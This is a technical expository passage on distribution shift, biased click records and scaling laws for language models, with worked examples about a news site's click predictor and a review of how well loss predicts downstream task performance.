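The comparison scores measure different things. For tumours and code, the comparison is with held-out data from the original setting. This can mislead, because the new setting may be harder. For instance, wheat heads that grow close together are difficult to pick out, even for a model trained on such fields. For wheat and land use, Koh and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same new images, one of which had trained partly on data from the new setting. This is close to measuring excess loss, since it separates the difficulty of the task from the effect of the shift. For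 reviews and comments, the comparison score is the average over all reviewers or comments.

Models can also perform worse on data collected later than their training data. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data from five sources. One task was to identify the category of a HuffPost article from its headline, with the split at 2015. Two others used hospital records to predict whether patients would die in hospital or return within 15 days. Performance fell by 20% on average across the benchmark. Yao and colleagues also cite a model that forecast flu from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but in 2013 its forecasts were double the actual incidence.

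Neither benchmark measures how often performance falls this much, because both teams chose data sets in which it fell substantially. Koh and colleagues also examined real shifts that caused no large drop, including changes over time in the sentiment of Amazon and Yelp reviews. The HuffPost task also differs from a news site's problem, which is to predict clicks rather than categories. An editor's idea of which stories count as politics probably changes more slowly than readers' interest in politics, so click predictions may become inaccurate sooner than category predictions.

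### Whether the better model stays better

A site choosing between two models may not need to know how far their accuracy will fall on new articles, as long as the model that was more accurate on past articles is still the more accurate one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models often keep their ranking in this way. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on held-out data from the original source.

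When each model's accuracy on the new data was plotted against its accuracy on the original data, with a standard rescaling of both axes, the points lay close to a straight line for many of the shifts. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation ($R^2=0.995$) when models trained on CIFAR-10 images were tested on a new set collected in a similar way. For satellite images from later years and different regions, $R^2$ was 0.984. Changing the size of the training set, the length of training or the settings moved a model along the line but seldom off it. Models that did better on the original data therefore tended to do better on the new data, but they still lost accuracy there, and the line doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

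The pattern did not hold for the tumour data. Models that were 95% accurate on data from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift between hospitals largely to differences in how they stain and photograph tissue. Testing on data from the original hospitals couldn't show which models would stay accurate despite these differences.

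Click records are probably more like tables of facts about people than like photographs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 methods on tables of census and traffic data, training models on one place or period and testing them on another. They found 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of these, a change in the link between features and outcomes accounted for more than half of the fall.

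| Data and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed link | $R^2$ between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

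Liu and colleagues constructed an artificial shift from younger to older people to change mainly the mix. Old accuracy predicted new accuracy best when the mix was the main change. But the size of the change in the link doesn't determine the correlation on its own, since the taxi data had the largest share of change in the link and still had a higher $R^2$ than the accident data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that photographs and text contain most of the information needed to label them, while tables often leave out important facts. Headlines are text, but whether someone clicks on one also depends on the reader and the day's events, which the headline doesn't describe. The one natural shift in which the mix dominated was between time periods rather than places. That is mildly encouraging for a site that only has to predict next month's clicks, though it comes from a single data set.

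### Records shaped by past choices

When a site starts using a model, the new tasks can already differ from those the model was trained on, even if the site's readers haven't changed, because an earlier system determined which outcomes were recorded.

Suppose half the visitors are sports fans, who click on sports stories 10% of the time, while other visitors click 2% of the time. The average click rate across all visitors is 6%. If the old system showed sports stories to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, the click rate in the records is 9.2%. More records of the same kind only reduce a model's uncertainty around the wrong number. Testing the model on held-out records doesn't reveal the problem, because the same system selected them.

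If the site's records identify the fans, only the mix has changed. The other visitors rise from 10% of the records to 50% of the audience, and $C$ is 5. If the records don't identify the fans, this is a changed link, because the same headline appears to draw a different response.

If the site knows the old system's probabilities, it can correct the bias by weighting each record by one over the probability that the system would show that visitor the story. Here the weights are 1.1 for fans and 10 for the others, and the weighted click rate is exactly 6%. But the few heavily weighted records make the estimate less precise, so 500 records give about the same precision as 180 unweighted ones. If the old system had shown the stories to 99% of fans and 1% of the others, 500 records would be equivalent to only about 20. If it had never shown them to the others, no weighting could recover their click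 rate.

A different bias arises when the old system reacts to early results. Suppose every article has a true click rate of 50%, on the shifted scale that Cai and colleagues use. The system shows each article to two visitors and drops it if neither clicks, which removes about a quarter of the articles. It shows each of the others to 500 visitors. The recorded click rate then averages about 38% across all the articles, including those dropped.

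Cai and colleagues suggest that a site without complete rows can create them by drawing repeatedly from the outcomes it has for each article, but this makes the problem of incomplete records worse. An article that the old system dropped after two failures would become a row of 500 failures, and the model would learn that an article with two early failures will never be clicked. Scoring the model only on recorded outcomes, in the order they occurred, avoids this error if the old system's choices depended only on information in the records. The model still gets little evidence of how articles perform after a bad start, which a program needs when deciding whether to drop an article.

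### Broader data and missing features

Training on a wider range of data helps in some cases. Miller and colleagues compared image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained only on task data, plotting accuracy on new data against accuracy on the original data. For wildlife camera photographs, the pre-trained models followed a clearly different line from the others. For CIFAR-10 and satellite images, both groups followed the same line, so pre-training gave no benefit on new data beyond what accuracy on the original data predicted. Pre-training also did not make accuracy at a new hospital more predictable. In synthetic tasks too, both the variety and the quantity of the training data mattered.

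Data from the new setting are more dependable. On the WILDS data sets where Koh and colleagues could train on a mixture of old and new data, the models did well on both. One model could therefore handle both settings, and the standard models did worse because they lacked examples from the new one.

Recording a missing feature can help as much. In the census data, a model trained in California was 81.7% accurate there but only 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a measure of how well each person speaks English, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but barely changed in California, at 81.8%, so the feature would have seemed useless if tested only in California. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) proposes a more general remedy, using a language model to convert each record and some background about the place into features that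 may stand in for missing variables. A news site could similarly add the date, the day's main events or an article's position on the page.

### Reweighting and robust training

Several training methods aim to produce models that perform well in a new setting without training on any data from it. Koh and colleagues tested three. Two look for patterns that hold across all the groups in the training data, and the third, Group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. On nine of the ten data sets, these methods did little or no better than standard training, and sometimes did much worse. Yao and colleagues compared 13 existing methods on data that change over time, and none closed the gap between performance on earlier and later data.

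The exception in WILDS was toxic comment detection, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. That group was a small minority of the training data, and all three methods gave it more weight. This result is consistent with the reweighting argument, since the group was already in the records and only its share was too small. Accuracy on the group was still far below the average of 92.2%.

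Reweighting can't add information to the data. If a site has 100 election stories among 10,000 articles, giving each one ten times the weight makes them count more in training, but the network still has only 100 examples to learn from. Reweighting old records also doesn't help if readers now respond differently to the same headlines.

### Detecting a shift

A classifier trained to distinguish this month's headlines from last year's can detect a change in the mix of headlines before anyone clicks. It can't detect a change in how headlines relate to clicks, because the headlines may look the same as before, so the site has to compare predictions with outcomes to find one.

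Average log-loss can fall while the predictions get worse, so it is a poor warning sign. A better check is to add up the differences between outcomes and predictions. If the model is right, these differences average zero whichever articles the program chooses, because the model makes each prediction before the outcome is known.

Suppose click rates follow the Beta distribution used earlier, with an average of 4%, and the average for new articles then rises to 5%. With ten new articles a day and 50 visitors per article, the model underestimates the click rate by one percentage point at the start of each row. It partly adjusts as clicks come in, so its average underestimate is about 0.7 points. After ten days and 5,000 visitors, the standard error of this average is about 0.3 points, which puts the underestimate only two to three standard errors from zero. Detecting a rise of a quarter in click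 rates would therefore take a week or two at a site of this size.

This check also misses mistakes about articles the program doesn't show. In the quiz example, the program mostly shows the familiar article and predicts its click rate correctly, so its predictions look accurate even though it loses a quarter of a click per visitor.

When some outcomes from the new setting are available, Liu and colleagues can look for where the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. They fit one model to the old data and one to the new, weight both datasets to cover the same range of inputs, and use a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differ most. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, this was among college-educated women over 31 who worked roughly full time in fields such as management, law and finance. The engineer can then collect more data on that group. Liu and colleagues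 present this as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis. They also conclude from their wider comparison that even a small amount of validation data from the new setting is very useful.

### Small trials before full use

A site can get that data by letting the new program serve a small random share of visitors while the old system serves the rest. The trial measures clicks on current articles directly, so it doesn't require the lowest achievable log-loss or any assumption that new tasks resemble old ones. Random assignment prevents the old system's pattern of choices from biasing the comparison.

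The main limit is the number of visitors. The site needs about 6,700 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 4% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. A site with 500 visitors a day would need almost four weeks, even if it split them equally. A site with 100,000 visitors a day could give the new program 5% of them and finish in a day or two. The trial also covers only the articles and readers of those days, so a program that passes in a quiet month could still fail during an election.

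Some deliberate exploration after the trial protects against later changes. In the quiz example, the program could show every new article to 20 visitors before relying on its predictions. If the quiz's click rate is really 75%, there is about a 90% chance that the program would then assign the higher rate a probability of at least 42%, and it would soon collect enough clicks to establish which rate is correct. If the rate is still 25%, the site loses about five clicks over the whole day by showing the quiz 20 times. These views also provide outcomes for articles that the model would have ruled out, which the site can use to train its next model.

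## Scaling laws for prediction loss

A trial on live visitors shows how a finished program performs, but a site has to decide how much data to collect long before that. It could train its network on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 past articles, fit a curve to the held-out losses, and extend the curve to estimate the loss with 80,000. Developers of language models use such curves, called *scaling laws*, to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The curves often predict total loss well, but they are much less reliable for excess loss, the quantity used in the regret theorems.

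### How developers fit the curve

A developer trains many small models that differ in their number of parameters, $N$, and their amount of training data, $D$, and measures each one's loss on data it has not yet learned from. The usual equation for these losses is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The term with $N$ is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the loss due to limited data. $E$ is the loss that would remain if model size and data were both unlimited. The developer fits the five constants to the measured losses, then puts in the $N$ and $D$ of a larger model to predict its loss before paying to train it.

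The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. If $\alpha$ is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by about a fifth, and halving that term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

This equation dates from 2022 and is still in use. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it to the lowest loss found for each combination of $N$ and $D$, so that badly chosen training settings don't distort the curve.

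### Four studies from 2017 to 2022

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error depends on the amount of training data, partly because they found existing bounds loose or even vacuous. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of the available data. In each case the error fell as a power of the number of training examples. The measured exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theories predicted 0.5 or 1.

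For models that predict the next word, the exponent was about 0.066. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much if the exponent were 0.5. Changing the type of network moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss of transformers trained on web text was proportional to $N^{-0.076}$ when data were plentiful and to $D^{-0.095}$ when the model was large enough, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Extended far enough, these curves would reach a loss near zero. That is impossible for text, since nobody can predict every word, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that the curves must flatten somewhere.

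*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) adds a constant to the power law and fits the resulting equation to images, videos, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues cite this study in place of a generalisation bound. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models and fitted the five-constant equation.

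| Study | Range | Exponents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Subsets of data spanning a factor of 100 to 1,000 | 0.07 to 0.35 for data | Only in curves for models of fixed size |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 0.076 for size, 0.095 for data | None |
| Henighan and colleagues | About 10,000 to a billion parameters | 0.13 to 0.24 for size, in images, video and mathematics | A separate one for each kind of data |
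| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 million to 16 billion parameters, 5 to 500 billion tokens | 0.34 for size, 0.28 for data | 1.69 nats per token |

Exponents from curves with and without a floor are not comparable. Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 describes how the total loss falls, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 describes only the part above the floor. With unlimited data, Hoffmann and colleagues' curve gives a total loss of 2.46 nats at 100 million parameters and 2.04 at a billion. A power law with no floor through those two points would have an exponent of 0.081, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076.

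The two kinds of curve diverge quickly beyond that range. At a trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' curve gives 1.72 nats. A curve with no floor that also passed through 2.04 nats at a billion parameters, and fell with an exponent of 0.076, would give 1.21.

Language models also differ from a click model in how they use their data. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly showed each model new text, so the model had to predict each token before learning from it. This made the training loss a fair estimate of the loss on fresh text, with almost no generalisation gap. A site that trains repeatedly on the same 10,000 articles could have a significant gap, and it can't assume that its scaling curve will have the same shape as a language model's.

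### A worked prediction

To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants give a predicted loss of

$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

nats per token. About 0.25 nats of this is *reducible*, meaning that a larger model with more data could in principle remove it.

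The same equation gives a loss of 1.99 nats for Gopher, an earlier model that took about as much computation to train but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. As predicted, Chinchilla had the lower loss on all 19 parts of a separate collection of text, but it also used a better optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size and data. The largest of the nine fixed computing budgets used to fit the curve was about 190 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so the prediction was a substantial extrapolation.

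### A refit that moved the floor

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the size, computation and loss of 245 of these runs from the colours and positions of points on a published chart. They left out five outliers and fitted the same equation to the other 240. Their constants give a noticeably different breakdown of Chinchilla's loss.

| Nats per token | Published constants | Refit |
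|---|---|---|
| Floor, $E$ | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |

The predicted loss changes by only 2%, but the reducible loss falls by more than a third. The floor rises by 0.127 nats, about 300 times the regret theorem's threshold of 0.0004 nats. The refit's standard error for the floor is 0.03 nats, 75 times the threshold. Text and clicks are different data, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but a site would need a far more precise estimate of its floor than anyone has obtained for text.

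One of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed that the discrepancy arose mainly because the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The smaller value made the program stop too early. The same mistake produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a key exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

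Rounding caused a smaller error. The paper gives $\beta$ as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. With the unrounded constants, the prediction for Chinchilla is 1.921 nats instead of 1.937.

The refit also resolved a contradiction about how to divide a computing budget. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so at a fixed cost, 1% more parameters means 1% less data. The best balance is where the gain from one cancels the loss from the other:

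$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left side and 0.046 on the right, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. The optimal ratio under these constants is about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods supported the ratio of 20 used for Chinchilla. With the refitted constants, both sides are about 0.028.

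### Different methods, different advice

For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Training works best if this rate falls to a low value by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a model measured partway through still had a high learning rate, and its loss was higher than a run scheduled to end at that point could have achieved. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the difference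 to extrapolation from the early part of training. Both teams' curves were smooth, so the bias from the training schedule could not be detected from smoothness alone.

The recommended model size also depends on the data and the fitting method. For Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' equation gives 40 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), another of their methods gives 73 billion when the training text is C4, a different collection of web pages.

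Recent work keeps the equation but applies it more cautiously. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters and shows that it stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal. For diffusion language models, which generate text differently, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar exponents but recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

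### Why researchers use curves instead of bounds

Despite these problems, a scaling law can predict the loss that a network will probably have, while a bound has to allow for the worst case. Developers fit the law to runs with the network, data and optimiser that they intend to use. They can then predict the loss before the large run starts, whereas compression bounds need the finished model.

Fitting a scaling law also gives an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which a held-out test can't provide. Henighan and colleagues interpret the constant in the fit as this minimum, which is the entropy of the data, and the rest of the fitted loss as the excess above it.

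This interpretation assumes that a transformer with unlimited size and data would match the true distribution exactly. That assumption looks reasonable for photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, where the fitted floor is about 600 nats per image and the fitted curve puts a billion-parameter model less than 4 nats above it. But the regret guarantee is vacuous until the excess loss falls to 0.2 nats per row, and this model's excess is almost 20 times that.

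In mathematics problems, the question determines the answer, so the true entropy is zero. But when Henighan and colleagues tested models on problems harder than those in training, the fitted floor was 0.28 nats per token in the curve for model size and 0.14 in the curve for computation. The fitted floor therefore can't be interpreted as entropy here, and it can include errors that further increases in the same quantity, model size or computation, wouldn't remove.

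A scaling law also comes with no proof of how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers often refit the curve to random resamples of their runs and report how much the constants vary. This shows how much the result depends on which runs they included, but it assumes that the equation has the right form.

### Two floors for the same measurements

For example, suppose a news site measures a model's held-out loss after training it on four different numbers of articles, and compares the results with two possible curves of the form $E+B/D^{\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of articles.

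| Training articles | Floor 0.1600, exponent 0.5 | Floor 0.1576, exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1640 | 0.1640 |
| 2,000 | 0.1628 | 0.1630 |
| 4,000 | 0.1620 | 0.1621 |
| 8,000 | 0.1614 | 0.1614 |
| 80,000 (extrapolated) | 0.1604 | 0.1598 |

Over the measured range, the curves differ by at most about 0.0002 nats. That was the margin of error when two simple models were compared on 2,280 held-out articles, so the site's measurements couldn't reliably show which curve was right. The choice hardly affects the predicted loss for ten times as much data, where the curves differ by less than 0.001 nats.

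The exponent makes a large difference to excess loss. With 8,000 articles, the excess is 0.0014 nats if the exponent is 0.5 and 0.0038 nats if it is 0.25. To reduce the excess to the regret threshold of 0.0004 nats, the site would need about 100,000 articles with the first exponent and about 65 million with the second. At ten articles a day, that would take 27 years with the first and nearly 18,000 years with the second.

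More measurements would help, especially with much larger numbers of articles, where the curves separate, but a site that could collect them would have less need to extrapolate.

### How far the predictions hold

The most impressive published prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal computer code that was not in the training set. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and describes the prediction as highly accurate. This is much better evidence than a curve fitted after the result is known. But it was one run, by a company that had designed its training methods to scale predictably, so it can't establish how often such predictions fail.

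Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the five-constant equation more systematically. They trained language models with up to 2 billion parameters, fitted the equation to the runs that used less computation, and used it to predict the loss of the runs that used more. It predicted well up to about 20 times the computation of the largest fitted run, but got worse quickly at 100 times and beyond. At about 1,000 times, the average error on the larger runs was 11 times the error on the fitted runs. The equation had the same weakness when Li and Maddison split Hoffmann and colleagues' data into low-computation and high-computation runs.

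These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. A curve for computation alone has to predict only the best loss at each budget, while the five-constant equation has to predict the loss for many combinations of size and data. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* makes this point when discussing how many runs each needs. The models and training methods also differed.

Li and Maddison propose an alternative that treats training as a series of noisy steps towards the minimum of a simple function. It has up to eight constants and also accounts for the number of examples in each update. It fitted the runs that used less compute less closely than the five-constant equation did, but its error was about the same on those that used more. A close fit to past runs is therefore a poor reason to trust an extrapolation, and developers do better to leave their largest runs out of the fit and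 test the predictions against them.

Curves can also depart from a power law within the measured range. Hestness and colleagues found that image classifiers with fewer than about 25 training images per category did little better than guessing. The error started to follow a power law only with more data. A site with a small archive could be in this early region and wrongly conclude from its measurements that more articles don't help.

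Some of Hestness and colleagues' language models drifted above the curve as the data grew. They took this as a sign of poor training settings, and larger updates and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Adjusting the settings is sensible, but it makes the law harder to refute, since a developer can always blame a bad result on them. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a slight bend. Lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs gave different projections, which suggests that the best models for large amounts of compute may be even smaller than their main results imply.

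Some fitted scaling laws contradict each other when extended far enough. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, when the computing budget $C$ is spent in the best way, loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$ and the amount of data used, $D$, grows as $C^{0.27}$. But under their data law, loss can fall no faster than $D^{-0.095}$, or about $C^{-0.026}$. If both curves continued, the loss would eventually drop below the lowest value the data law allows. Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict for small images. The point where the curves cross is very sensitive to the exponents, so it gives little idea of when one of the laws will fail.

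### Theories of the exponents

If theory could supply the exponents, a site wouldn't have to estimate them from a few noisy measurements. Li and Maddison describe one family of theories, based on linear regression with a very large number of inputs. Suppose the $i$-th most important pattern in the data contributes an amount proportional to $i^{-p}$ to the loss until the model learns it. A model with $N$ parameters learns the first $N$ patterns, and the rest contribute

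$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-p}\approx\frac{N^{-(p-1)}}{p-1}.$$

The loss therefore follows a power law in $N$ with exponent $p-1$. This explains the shape of the curve, but only by assuming a power law in the data. Nobody knows $p$ for headlines and clicks, and estimating it would require the same kind of experiment as fitting the curve directly.

### From text and images to clicks

The four studies from 2017 to 2022 did not include click records, so someone building a recommender can use their method but would need to fit new constants. Even presenting the same data differently can change the exponent. For photographs at 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.24 for model size, so halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times as many parameters. For the same photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, the exponent was 0.13, so halving it takes about 200 times as many.

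Recommenders and other models of outcome sequences also learn in two ways, which need separate curves. Within a row, the model estimates one article's click rate from its visitors. This is like estimating a coin's bias by counting heads, for which Hestness and colleagues derive an exponent of 0.5. Across rows, the model learns how headlines relate to click rates, and the exponent is unknown. In the curve for learning across rows, $D$ increases only with new articles, not with more visitors to old ones.

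Two studies provide some evidence about how scaling affects loss on unfamiliar data. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web text and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other collections. As the models grew, loss on these collections fell almost in parallel with loss on web text, with a small gap that widened very slowly. Training time made no difference beyond its effect on web-text loss. Similarly, Henighan and colleagues found that models of different sizes did about equally well on hard mathematics problems if they had the same training loss.

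When new data resemble the training data, improvements on one tend to carry over to the other. The gap in loss between books and web pages may exist simply because books are harder to predict. If part of the gap is excess loss, enlarging the model doesn't remove that part.

When the link between headlines and clicks changes, more of the old data can make predictions worse. In the earlier quiz example, the predictor's extra log-loss depended on how much probability it had given the new click rate in advance. If no past quiz had that rate, a standard estimate of its probability is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of past quizzes. This is about 1% after 100 quizzes and about 0.01% after 10,000, so the extra log-loss can reach 4.6 nats after 100 quizzes and 9.2 after 10,000. Over the same period, the held-out loss on past quizzes would have improved.

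## Whether lower loss predicts better performance on tasks

A site's developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much ten times as many articles would lower log-loss, but the developer wants more clicks. The regret theorems usefully link log-loss to clicks only when the excess loss is too small for any developer to confirm. The developer therefore needs to fit a second curve that predicts task performance from loss. Language-model researchers have fitted many such curves, mostly for question-answering tests, and found them much less reliable than the curves for loss.

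### Predicting error rates from loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted both curves to results from a collection of 104 models, which had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their first curve predicts loss from the amount of computation and the number of training tokens per parameter. The second converts the loss $L$ into the share of test questions that a model gets wrong:

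$$\mathrm{Err}(L)=\epsilon-k\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate that a model approaches as its loss grows, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are two more fitted constants. On this curve, each further drop of 0.1 nats in loss reduces the error rate by more than the one before.

Gadre and colleagues then combined the two curves to predict the error rates of their largest models, using about a twentieth of the computation needed to train one of them. The table gives the relative error of each prediction.

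| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBook QA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

Predictions of the average across tests are very accurate, probably because irregularities in the individual tests partly cancel, but predictions for single tests are often useless. If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% would mean that the curve had predicted either 54% or 6%. Similarly, a news site's curve for average regret could be accurate overall but far off on election days.

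The choice of tests also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten percentage points above guessing. Fitting the second curve also required larger models than fitting the first. When they left a model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, the prediction error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had fitted the loss curve without that model, and it still predicted losses to within 0.7% for a run that used 300 times as much computation as the runs it was fitted to.

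### All-or-nothing scores

Researchers have reported "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model's loss on each digit of an answer is $\ell$ nats, so it gets a digit right with probability $e^{-\ell}$. If errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, its score on five-digit answers is $e^{-5\ell}$.

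| Loss per digit (nats) | One digit right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

A short test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.7% has about an even chance of getting none of 100 questions right, which would make it seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they generated more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Performance also improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

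Some researchers dispute that a better score removes the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where it does not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the smoother scores can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. One such score is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. With four equally common answers, a model that always puts all its probability on the first has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each answer 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither model's predictions depend on the question.

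### The role of wrong answers

In a multiple-choice test, a larger model can give the right answer more probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong. Suppose the smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 2% among all possible continuations, and the most likely wrong answer 1%. The larger model gives them 4% and 5%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 3.2 nats instead of 3.9, but it chooses the wrong answer.

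Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability is lost when log probabilities are converted into benchmark scores. Using five families of language models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed answers, the share fell to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Using the Brier score did not restore them. To predict accuracy, a developer would therefore need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, which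 the overall loss doesn't measure.

Click prediction has only two outcomes, so this problem can't arise for a single article, but it can when the program compares articles. Suppose article A has a true click rate of 5% and article B has 4%, but the model predicts 4.45% for A and 4.55% for B. A program that always follows the highest prediction shows B and loses one click per hundred visitors. A slightly better model that swaps the two predictions would avoid this, although its log-loss would be only about 0.0001 nats per prediction lower. A much larger improvement in log-loss that left the order unchanged would gain no clicks. With Thompson sampling the change is less abrupt, because the program sometimes shows the article with the lower prediction.

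### How often the second curve fits

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tests from Gadre and colleagues' study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. This is compatible with the accurate predictions for the average of 17 tests, but a developer interested in one particular task cannot assume that performance on it will improve predictably as loss falls.

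Models trained on different collections have to be compared on the same validation text, and Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of that text can reverse the comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed better when loss was measured on programming code. Similarly, a site comparing two archives of headlines as training data could choose the worse one if it measured loss on sports stories and then used the model for politics.

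Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell as loss decreased in Gadre and colleagues' data, but followed a clean curve in another project, which used more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in that second project, apparently because the project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues rely on only these two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods could make the curves more reliable. Their 39% describes one set of tests under current practice, not the chance that a new task will scale well.

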